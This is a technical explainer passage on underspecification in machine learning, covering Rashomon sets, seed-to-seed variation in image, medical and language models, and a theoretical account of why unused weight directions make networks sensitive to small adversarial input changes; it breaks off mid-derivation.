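# Underspecification in trained models, and how constraints on what a model may learn reduce its sensitivity to small input changes

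## What does it mean for a trained model to be underspecified?

In machine learning, a training procedure is underspecified when many different models pass the same accuracy test and the procedure gives no reason to prefer the one it returns. A simple version of the problem is the equation x + y = 10, which has two unknowns and infinitely many solutions, including (3, 7) and (9, 1). Either pair works if only the sum matters, but x − y is −4 for the first pair and 8 for the second, and the equation doesn't determine which is correct. Adding an independent fact, such as x = 3, leaves a single solution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) introduces the idea with the same comparison, a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations.

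A trained model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient record, and returns an output, such as a label or a risk score. Training selects this function from a hypothesis space, which is the set of all functions the learning procedure could return. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives as examples the decision trees of a fixed depth and the neural networks with a fixed number of layers. In a neural network, each setting of the internal weights yields one function, and training searches these settings, guided by the training loss, which is the average penalty for wrong answers on the training examples.

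A model may achieve a low training loss just by memorising the training examples. Developers therefore set aside some examples at random before training and measure the finished model's error on them. Low error on these held-out examples is evidence that the model will do well on future inputs from the same source (the training distribution), but much weaker evidence about inputs from anywhere else.

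Write $L(f)$ for the expected error, or risk, of a function $f$ on the training distribution, $\mathcal{F}$ for the hypothesis space and $f^*$ for the best function in it. The near-optimal set is

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \,\},$$

that is, every function whose risk is within $\epsilon$ of the best. Nobody can observe $L(f)$ exactly, so in practice held-out error stands in for it. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is a choice, and Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, put its usual size at a loss of 1 to 3% in accuracy. Setting it to zero would be too strict, because a model that scores slightly worse during development may turn out slightly better in use.

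D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline (the whole procedure from data to finished model) underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar risk. This is a problem when those predictors behave differently on inputs unlike the training data, because a pipeline that selects only on held-out error will choose among them arbitrarily, even if a better-behaved one is available. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a later summary for general readers, describes underspecification as the gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and the ones the pipeline enforces. For example, a hospital may want its eye-disease classifier to work with a new type of camera, but if the held-out images all come from the old camera, no step of the pipeline enforces that requirement. Checking whether the classifier meets it takes a stress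 test, an evaluation on inputs chosen to reveal behaviour that ordinary held-out accuracy does not measure.

### Structural conflict, a different failure

Accurate models also fail because of structural conflicts, in which the most accurate model on the training distribution must rely on a feature that misleads in deployment. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of surgical ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images of skin growths. They photographed 130 lesions, 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without violet marker on the skin. The network correctly cleared 84.1% of the harmless moles without ink but 45.8% with it, which raised the number of false alarms from about 17 to about 58.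 When the researchers cropped the ink out of the photographs, the network cleared 97.2%. They suggest that the ink misled the network because it appeared more often in the training images of melanomas.

The conflict arises because the doctor who drew the mark may have used information that the photograph does not contain. The ink is then a real clue to the diagnosis in the training data, and a model that ignores it is less accurate on that data. The clue is missing in deployment, because the model is meant to help the doctor make the judgement that the ink records. If the tolerance is small, every model in the near-optimal set uses the ink, so retraining does not solve the problem.

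In an underspecified problem, the near-optimal set already contains the well-behaved model. Repeated training can therefore help to distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict. Copies of a system that differ only in their random starting point should share the same defect under a structural conflict, but fail to different degrees under underspecification. Agreement among the copies is weaker evidence than disagreement, because changing the starting point reaches only part of the near-optimal set. In a structural conflict, forbidding the use of ink lowers accuracy on the training distribution if the ink carries information that nothing else in the image does. By contrast, excluding the badly behaved members of an underspecified set may leave accuracy unchanged, and D'Amour and colleagues read their own results as a sign that it can.

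Underspecification may be the better description of the ink case. It would be if the lesion alone were enough for a diagnosis, because the ink would then be redundant and a model that ignored it would be just as accurate. The network's good performance on the cropped images is weak evidence that the lesion is enough, but 130 lesions from one study are too few to be sure.

### An epidemic with two unknowns

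Neural networks have too many weights for anyone to see the ambiguity directly. D'Amour and colleagues therefore begin with a model that has two parameters, the standard SIR model of an epidemic. It divides a population of size $N$ into people who are susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered ($R$), and describes how the numbers change from day to day:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta \frac{I}{N} S, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta \frac{I}{N} S - \frac{I}{D}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{I}{D}.$$

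Here $\beta$ is the rate at which infected people pass the disease on, and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The task is to estimate both from early case counts and then forecast the rest of the epidemic. D'Amour and colleagues generated the data from these same equations, so the model has the correct form and the only difficulty is estimating $\beta$ and $D$.

Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible. $S/N$ is close to 1, and the middle equation reduces to

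$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I.$$

Infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the infectious period, so the early counts can determine only that difference. Suppose it is 0.2 a day, so that cases double about every three and a half days. A transmission rate of 0.4 with an infectious period of 5 days gives this growth rate, because 0.4 − 1/5 = 0.2. So does a rate of 0.3 with a period of 10 days, because 0.3 − 1/10 = 0.2. Both pairs therefore fit the early counts equally well.

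Their forecasts diverge once susceptible people begin to run out. The reproduction number $R_0 = \beta D$, the average number of people one case infects at the start, is 2 for the five-day disease and 3 for the ten-day disease. Infections peak when the susceptible share has fallen to $1/R_0$. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating shows that the share of the population infected at that moment is $1 - (1 + \ln R_0)/R_0$. The table gives results for four pairs, calculated from the equations rather than taken from D'Amour and colleagues.

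| Infectious period $D$ | Transmission rate $\beta$ | Early growth per day | Reproduction number | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.20 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| 5 days | 0.40 | 0.2 | 2 | 15% |
| 10 days | 0.30 | 0.2 | 3 | 30% |
| 20 days | 0.25 | 0.2 | 5 | 48% |

In a city of a million people, the five-day and ten-day versions differ by about 150,000 simultaneous infections, yet both fit the early case counts equally well. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, two fits that matched the observed data identically gave peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Which fit the search found depended on its starting value of $D$.

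A fact from outside the case counts removes the ambiguity. If studies of patients show that people stay infectious for 5 days, then $\beta$ must be 0.2 + 1/5 = 0.4, and only one forecast remains. According to D'Amour and colleagues, realistic epidemic models that have informed policy use data on the course of infection in patients to help fix $D$, and data on contacts between people to help fix $\beta$. The added fact eliminates alternatives that fitted the early counts equally well, without improving the fit.

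A more precise fact about the disease eliminates more forecasts. Knowing only that the infectious period lies between 5 and 7 days leaves possible peaks from 15% to about 22%. A false assumption narrows the forecasts as much as a true one, so a modeller who wrongly took the period to be 10 days would get a single forecast with twice the true peak, and the error would not show in the early counts.

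### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians described underspecification long before it had that name. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) called it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of one incident. In his example, an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five. There are about 140,000 subsets to choose from, and typically many of them give an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations, in which only one variable appears more than once, so an analyst would draw a different conclusion from each about which variables matter. He also reported training a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data from different random starting weights and finding 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

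*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) uses the name Rashomon set for models that perform well relative to a chosen reference model. Later papers mostly use the best model in the hypothesis space as the reference, which makes the Rashomon set the same as the near-optimal set. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) treats underspecification as the same effect at the scale of modern neural networks. In D'Amour's view, the problem grew as models became more accurate, because the gains in accuracy came from searching ever larger hypothesis spaces.

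While Breiman was concerned with explanation, *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) examines the predictions themselves. It defines predictive multiplicity as the existence of competing models, all nearly as accurate as the best, that give conflicting predictions. Its smallest example has 100 data points, 25 at each corner of a square, with positive labels at two opposite corners and negative labels at the other two. No straight line separates the labels, so a linear classifier can get at most three corners right. Four classifiers do this, each wrong about a different corner. All four have an error of 25%, but any two disagree on half of the points. In a well-known dataset of real records on reoffending, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one disagreed with it on over 17% of the individuals.

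Marx and colleagues also prove a limit on this disagreement. When the answer is yes or no, two models can differ on a case only if one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which they differ cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. For the best model and a competitor, that sum is at most $2L(f^*) + \epsilon$, where $L(f^*)$ is the best model's error rate and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. If the best model errs on 2% of cases and the tolerance is 1%, no competitor can disagree with it on more than 5% of cases. The bound applies only to the distribution on which the errors were counted. Very accurate models must therefore agree on almost all inputs from that distribution, and any large differences between them must be on other inputs.

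### Inputs altered on purpose

Some of those other inputs are very close to familiar ones. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model give a wrong output. The definition assumes that the alteration is too small to change the correct answer.

A norm measures how small a change is. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a change to an image is the largest change to any single pixel value, the $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, and the $\ell_0$ norm counts how many values differ. The perturbation budget, written $\eta$ here, is the largest change the attacker may make under the stated norm. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) gives 8/255 under the $\ell_\infty$ norm as the most common budget in tests on images, which lets each pixel value change by up to about 3% of its range.

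Sensitivity is how much a model's output can change when its input changes by a given small amount. For classifiers, researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under the strongest attack tried within the budget. The quantity behind it is a worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write it as an expected loss, which in the present notation is

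$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \eta} \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where $\delta$ is the change, $y$ the correct answer and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong one. Computing the maximum exactly is usually infeasible. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit that a better attack can lower.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. An adaptive attack is designed using knowledge of the defence it targets, and NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, counts it as a kind of white-box attack. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use, because a defence can make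 standard attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples.

The worst case matters even when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion times, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a deliberate search may find it.

The near-optimal set is defined by $L(f)$, the average error on unaltered inputs, and not by the largest error that changes to those inputs can cause. Two models can therefore have the same average error and very different worst-case errors. D'Amour lists domain knowledge, "in the form of well-motivated constraints", among the ways to resolve the Rashomon effect, and in the epidemic example one such fact was enough. Can ruling out some of the equally accurate models also leave ones that are less sensitive to adversarial changes? This is a harder test, because a constraint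 might discard thousands of models but keep the fragile ones, or protect a model against standard attacks but not against an attacker who knows the constraint.

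## How do we know that equally accurate models behave differently?

Researchers can't list every model in a large neural network's near-optimal set, but they can draw a few and compare them. The simplest way is to run the same pipeline several times and change only the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The seed determines arbitrary details of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples, so a developer has no reason to prefer one seed to another. If the resulting models score alike on held-out data but differently on a stress test, the pipeline did not determine the behaviour that the stress test measures.

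In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues applied this protocol to image classifiers, medical models and language models. After confirming that the copies had nearly equal held-out accuracy, they ran stress tests suited to each task. Some measured accuracy separately for subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Others used data from a different source, such as a new camera, or altered an input in a way that should not affect the answer.

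A spread in stress-test scores can have innocent causes, so they checked three properties of it:

- **Size.** They compared the spread on the stress test with the spread on held-out data, or with the differences between other kinds of model.
- **Predictability.** They computed the rank correlation between held-out accuracy and stress-test score, which is 1 if both put the copies in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. A high correlation would mean that ordinary testing could already identify the better copies.
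- **Systematic difference.** Any finite test set produces some spread by luck, so they looked for signs that the copies really processed the inputs differently.

### Image classifiers

The largest experiment used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and tested them on ImageNet-C, which contains the ImageNet test photographs with simulated damage such as blur or pixelation. They repeated the experiment with 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network already trained on a far bigger image collection. The BiT copies shared that early training and differed only in fine-tuning, the final stage, which adapted them to ImageNet. The researchers also tested on ObjectNet, a set of new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

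The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points. The damage is at its highest level.

| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
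| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on undamaged ones. If the scores on pixelated photographs followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about 11 points apart. The spread on brightened photographs was only about three times that on undamaged ones, so the seed matters much more for some kinds of damage than for others. More data and a larger network made BiT more accurate on every test, but its copies still varied widely when the contrast changed.

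Chance cannot explain the result for pixelation. The ImageNet test set has 50,000 photographs, so if each copy's successes and failures were independent of one another, the standard deviation between copies would be at most about 0.2 points, whether or not the photographs were damaged. The observed standard deviation is 0.1 points on undamaged photographs but 2.4 points on pixelated ones, more than ten times that limit.

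A much larger experiment supports the assumption that such copies are equally accurate on ordinary data. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and some runs exceeded 95%. Jordan then split the test photographs in half. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so almost all of their advantage was luck.

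The networks' mistakes on different photographs were also almost independent of each other. About 36.2% of the networks classified one photograph correctly, 60.7% classified another correctly, and 21.8% got both right. If the results were independent, the last figure would be the product of the first two, 22.0%. Jordan found large, genuine differences in accuracy between runs only when training was unstable or when the test data came from a different distribution, as in a stress test.

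If differences in held-out accuracy are mostly noise, they cannot predict much else. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a copy's accuracy on undamaged photographs and its accuracy on damaged ones. A developer who kept the copy with the best held-out score would therefore have no reason to expect it to be more accurate than the others on pixelated images.

The ObjectNet result is less dramatic. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 50.9% of the ObjectNet photographs, against 24.5% of the ImageNet photographs from the same categories. Some of that increase is expected, because models that make more mistakes can disagree more often. A permutation test gives stronger evidence by comparing the observed spread in accuracy with the spread expected if errors were distributed among the copies at random. The spread on ObjectNet would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002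 for ResNet-50 and lower for BiT), whereas the spread on ImageNet was not unusual. For BiT, held-out accuracy partly predicted accuracy on ObjectNet, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

### Medical models

The clearest medical case is a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies on photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera that was absent from training. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera's images than on the standard test set. Some extra variation would be expected because there were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a test that accounted for the sample sizes still found a difference (p = 0.007).

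Two of the copies also differed clearly in calibration on the new camera, although their calibration was almost identical on the four familiar ones. Calibration is how closely a model's predicted risks match how often the disease is present. In a clinic with the new camera, the same predicted risk would therefore correspond to a different chance of disease depending on which copy the clinic had installed.

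A second experiment tested ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions, and its results are much weaker. The copies' accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but some of these groups were small, so D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation chance would produce. Sampling noise could account for the spread in three of the four types tested (p = 0.29, 0.54 and 0.42), and only the fourth stood out (p = 0.03). If there were no real effect, four independent tests would still have about an 11% chance of giving at least one result that low. D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and on its own it would not establish underspecification.

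The third medical model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. The data covered 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Hospital staff usually take routine blood samples in the morning and order extra ones for patients who need closer monitoring, so the timing of a test can indicate a patient's risk. This relationship depends on the hospital's routine as well as the patient's condition, and it may not hold in another hospital.

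D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model, with five seeds for each of three network designs. On unaltered records, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on a measure of precision and recall. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and spread further apart. Two versions with the same design but different seeds also changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times.

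### Language models and genetic scores

For language, D'Amour and colleagues used BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018. They trained it from scratch with five random seeds and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times, for a total of 100 models per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The stress test compared the rating for the pair "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with the rating for the same pair when "man" replaced "woman". A model without gender stereotypes should give both pairs the same rating.

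The researchers measured the correlation between the gap in the two ratings and the real share of women in each profession. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the copies, although all of them performed the main task about equally well. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 between different types of model, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type. Accuracy was almost unrelated to stereotyping in both tasks, so a model does not need strong stereotypes to be accurate. In the pronoun task, models that shared their initial training tended to stereotype to a similar degree, so a developer who only fine-tunes a model may inherit a bias that an earlier seed introduced.

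A third language task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one of the standard test sets, but their scores varied much more on most stress tests. Held-out accuracy predicted little about a model's score on most of these tests, though it did help with misspelled sentences, where the rank correlation was about 0.4. A good score on one stress test also rarely predicted a good score on another, unless both tests covered the same weakness.

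A polygenic risk score is usually a linear model that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. People tend to inherit some variants together, so analysts cannot easily tell from the data which variant in such a cluster has the effect, and they keep one representative from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for the pressure inside the eye by choosing different representatives at random. The scores were about equally accurate for British participants in UK Biobank, a large health study, but their accuracy varied far more for the "non-British" participants. The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135. A standard method for choosing representatives did slightly better than random choice in the British group and no better in the other.

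### Is this only data drift?

A sceptic could attribute all these results to data drift, the familiar problem of models getting worse when the data change. *A 6 or a 9?* (Zuin and Veloso, 2025) defines data drift as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers. The inputs may change, as with a new camera, or their relation to the answers may change. Either change can make a model fail, even if training left nothing undetermined.

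But drift by itself, like a structural conflict, should harm identically trained models equally. All 50 ResNet-50 copies were tested on the same pixelated photographs, so the photographs cannot explain why some copies did much better than others. The copies differed only in their training seed, so training must have already created the difference that drift exposed.

All the copies share much of the failure. Pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points, while the standard deviation between copies was 2.4 points. Even the best copy would probably have scored only about 25%, so training again and keeping the best result would not have solved the problem. This shared loss may come from information that pixelation destroys, from a structural conflict, or from a tendency that this pipeline gives every copy whatever its seed. BiT scored 55.5% on the same photographs, so much of the information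 survives pixelation. But BiT had more training data and was also more accurate on ordinary photographs, so its score doesn't show that an equally robust ResNet-50 exists.

Zuin and Veloso hypothesise that equally good models behave alike only on data from the training distribution, so disagreement among them can warn of drift. This can be true only to a degree, since two ResNet-50 copies disagree on 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Agreement is also weak reassurance, because models can agree and all be wrong, as Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*.

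### Newer medical models

ResNet-50 and BERT are old models, and newer studies suggest that the effect of the seed varies greatly between pipelines. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) reports on four chest X-ray models, each fine-tuned again with three new seeds. The standard deviation of the average AUC was at most 0.001 for two of the models, 0.006 for the third and 0.014 for the fourth. Three seeds are few, but the results for the two stable models suggest that a new seed doesn't always change performance noticeably.

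The training objective may matter too. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compares chest X-ray models by whether their internal representations place the same images closest together. Models trained on diagnostic labels with different seeds shared few of these nearest neighbours, while those trained on the images without such labels shared many more. The experiment again used only three seeds per method, and different internal representations need not lead to different diagnoses.

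Even modest variation complicates comparisons between methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) reports standard deviations between seeds of 0.002 to 0.024, on scales that run to 1, from earlier medical imaging studies. In the paper's own simulations, where each method varied by 0.01, an apparent advantage of one percentage point was likely to be false however large the test set was. The simulations may exaggerate the problem. The earlier studies tested on only 16 to 188 cases, so some of the measured variation is the sampling noise that Jordan identified, and Sanchez and colleagues expect the overall variation to shrink on larger test sets.

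### Choices other than the seed

Changing the seed explores only part of the near-optimal set. Developers also choose an optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training), a learning rate, a way of setting the initial weights and a way of representing the data. Each choice can favour some solutions over others without changing held-out error. D'Amour and colleagues therefore say that their protocol underestimates the effect of underspecification.

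Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of optimizer choice in *Same Error, Different Function*. Their models forecast the next day's volatility, the size of price movements, for S&P 500 stocks. They combined four network architectures with three optimizers, trained each combination with 13 seeds, and evaluated the models on 564,795 held-out observations. The average errors did not differ significantly in 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations. Since this does not prove the errors were equal, they also tested whether the errors matched within a tolerance of 0.005, just under 1% of the typical error score, and 31 of the 66 pairs passed.

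Cortesi and colleagues retrained the networks from the same initial weights, with the data in the same order, to separate the optimizer's effect from the seed's. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimizer changed the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as rerunning either optimizer with new seeds. The exception was the comparison of the optimizers Adam and Muon on a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The predictions of paired networks differed by 5 to 17% of the typical forecast error, although the size of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it.

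These differences are moderate, but they can affect decisions. Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to rank stocks by volatility and build portfolios. Two networks of the same architecture earned nearly the same return for the risk taken, before trading costs, but one replaced 16.3% of its portfolio each day and the other 10.5%. The comparison includes years on which the networks had trained, so it illustrates a difference in behaviour but is weak evidence about future profits. A simple linear model, built on the prior knowledge that volatility persists over weeks, months and quarters, had the lowest error in the study.

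The kidney model shows why agreement between seeds is weak evidence. Versions trained with different seeds tended to rely on the timing and selection of blood tests, and differed only in how much. But when D'Amour and colleagues removed the recorded time from the inputs, a newly trained model was just as accurate on held-out data. This restriction showed that the model didn't need the recorded time to reach that accuracy, which changing the seed had not revealed. The researchers describe the result as preliminary.

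### Differences under small input changes

Most of these stress tests involve large changes, such as heavy pixelation or a new population. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) examines very small ones. Le and Cao used a verification program that tries to prove that no change to a given image within the perturbation budget can alter the network's output. Certified robustness is the share of images for which the proof succeeds, so it is a lower bound on true robustness, while measured robust accuracy is an upper bound.

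Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At one perturbation budget, the program certified an average of 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. They verified only 100 images per network, but chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 5 points in a sample that size. Networks with more certified images in one half of the sample also had more in the other half, with a correlation of at least 0.966, so the differences came from the networks rather than the choice of images.

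A second set of ten networks, which identified frost in photographs of Mars, gives much weaker evidence. The standard deviation of certified robustness was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six budgets, close to what chance would produce. At the largest budget, it was 11.8 points. The correlation between the two halves of the images was as low as 0.311.

The MNIST networks had only four layers, and some of the variation may come from how they were trained and tested. Le and Cao stopped each training run when it reached a set accuracy on the test images, which helped make the accuracies equal but may have given some networks more training than others. They also limited each proof to five minutes, so some images may have gone uncertified because the program ran out of time. Even so, a spread of 28.9 points among networks with almost the same accuracy is strong evidence that held-out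 accuracy does not always determine sensitivity to small changes. D'Amour and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically for a simplified network, in which a small shift chosen to harm one model barely affects another equally accurate model.

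## Why would an underspecified model react to changes too small to notice?

Training data contain no information about directions in which the data never vary. A model can respond strongly to changes in such a direction and still score perfectly on held-out data, because the held-out examples don't vary in that direction either. If there are many such directions, tiny changes in each can add up to a large change in the output.

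A toy classifier shows the arithmetic. Its inputs have 101 coordinates. The first coordinate, $x_0$, carries the label: it is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. The other 100 are zero in every training example and every held-out example. The classifier computes the score

$$s(x) = x_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{100} w_j x_j$$

and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. The weight on $x_0$ is 1. The other weights only ever multiply zeros, so they have no effect on accuracy and can take any value.

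Suppose each of these 100 weights has size 0.3, some positive and some negative, and a positive example has a score of 1. An attacker moves each unused coordinate by 0.04, down where its weight is positive and up where its weight is negative. Each move lowers the score by 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.012, so all 100 lower it by 1.2. The new score is −0.2, so the answer is wrong. To flip the answer by changing $x_0$ alone, the attacker would have to move it by more than 1, which is over half the distance between the two classes.

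Random noise of the same size would almost never have this effect. If each coordinate moved by 0.04 in a random direction, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically shift by only 0.3 × 0.04 × √100 = 0.12. A second classifier whose 100 weights have different random signs is equally accurate, but an attack designed for the first classifier affects it like random noise, so its score would also typically shift by only 0.12.

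Setting the 100 weights to zero gives a classifier that fits the data equally well and is unaffected by the attack. The fragile and the robust classifier are both in the near-optimal set, and no amount of extra data from the same source could distinguish them. But the example doesn't explain why training would return weights of size 0.3 when zero would fit the data just as well.

### Weights that training never changes

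The answer depends on the model's initial weights. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied data that lie exactly in a linear subspace, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line or plane through the origin. The directions perpendicular to the subspace correspond to the toy classifier's unused coordinates.

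Real images come close to this condition. Melamed and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. An image in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, but they found that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 account for 95%. For the 784-pixel digits of MNIST, the figures are 86 and 153.

Their network has one hidden layer of $m$ neurons and computes

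$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x),$$

where $w_i$ is the list of weights that neuron $i$ applies to the input, and $u_i$ is the weight that the output gives to that neuron. The sign of $f(x)$ is the predicted label. A neuron is active when $w_i \cdot x$ is positive, and only active neurons contribute to the output. Each entry of $w_i$ starts as a random number with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. This is a standard choice. The output weights stay fixed at $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$, so training changes only the $w_i$.

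Gradient descent adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. For an active neuron, the effect of $w_i$ on the output is $u_i x$, a multiple of the training example itself. Every update to $w_i$ is therefore a sum of multiples of training examples. All the examples lie in the subspace, so the update does too. The part of $w_i$ perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value throughout training. Similarly, the update to $w_j$ in the toy classifier is proportional to $x_j$, which is always zero.

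These leftover random weights make the output sensitive. The gradient of the output with respect to the input gives the direction in which the output changes fastest, and its length gives the rate of change. Let $g$ be the part of this gradient perpendicular to the subspace, at an input $x_0$ that lies in the subspace. Melamed and colleagues prove that

$$\|g\| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{k\,l}{2\,m\,d}}$$

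with probability at least $1 - e^{-l/16}$ over the random starting weights. Here $k$ is the number of neurons active at $x_0$, $m$ the total number of neurons, $l$ the number of unused directions and $d$ the total number of input dimensions. The bound depends on two fractions, the share of neurons that are active and the share of directions that are unused.

The bound follows from adding random vectors. The perpendicular gradient $g$ is the sum of the leftover parts of the $k$ active neurons, each multiplied by $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. Each leftover part has $l$ random entries of variance $1/d$, so the expected squared length of the sum is $kl/(md)$. When there are many unused directions, the actual squared length is very unlikely to be less than half of this.

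If half the neurons are active and 90% of the directions are unused, the bound is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.9 / 2} \approx 0.47$. An input of 784 values, each of size about 1, has a length of √784 = 28. If the network's output is 1 and the gradient stays at 0.47, a step of about 2.1 brings the output to zero. The step is less than 8% of the input's length, and its direction is unrelated to either class.

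### From a steep gradient to an adversarial example

However, the gradient may change as the input moves, because some neurons switch on and others switch off. The output may then level out before it changes sign, so Melamed and colleagues prove separately that moving the input can change the label.

They construct the change from the leftover random weights. For an input that the network labels positive, they add up the leftover parts of all neurons with negative output weights and subtract those of all neurons with positive output weights. Independent random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so each neuron responds mainly to its own term in this sum. A step in the direction of the sum therefore raises the input to every neuron that pushes the output down, and doesn't raise the input to any neuron that pushes it up. If the step is long enough, the output becomes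 negative. The opposite step works for inputs labelled negative. Apart from the sign, the same direction works for every input in the subspace, and only the length of the step varies.

The length is at most

$$8\sqrt{2}\;|f(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{l}},$$

where $k'$ is the number of active neurons that push against the current answer. If $k'/m$ and $l/d$ stay fixed as the dimension grows, the necessary step is proportional to the output. Melamed and colleagues argue that the output for the examples nearest the decision boundary grows no faster than the square of $\log d$, because training practically stops once every example is well classified. The length of a typical input grows as $\sqrt{d}$, which is much faster in the long run. In very high dimensions, the step is therefore tiny compared with the input.

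The theorem is better evidence for the cause of the sensitivity than for how large it is in any real network, because it guarantees little at ordinary sizes. If a quarter of the neurons are active and push against the answer, and 90% of the directions are unused, the formula allows a step about 48 times the size of the output. For an output of 1, that is longer than the whole 784-value input. The proof also requires the network to be narrow, with $l \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$. With 90% of the directions unused, this limits a network for 784-pixel images to three hidden neurons, and one for ImageNet photographs of 150,528 values to fewer than 200. Melamed and colleagues describe the width restriction as a limitation of their proof technique, and their experiments show the effect in much wider networks.

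### Smaller starting weights and weight penalties

If leftover random weights cause the sensitivity, making them smaller should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues prove this for the gradient. When the starting weights have standard deviation $\sigma_0$, the perpendicular gradient is, with high probability, at most

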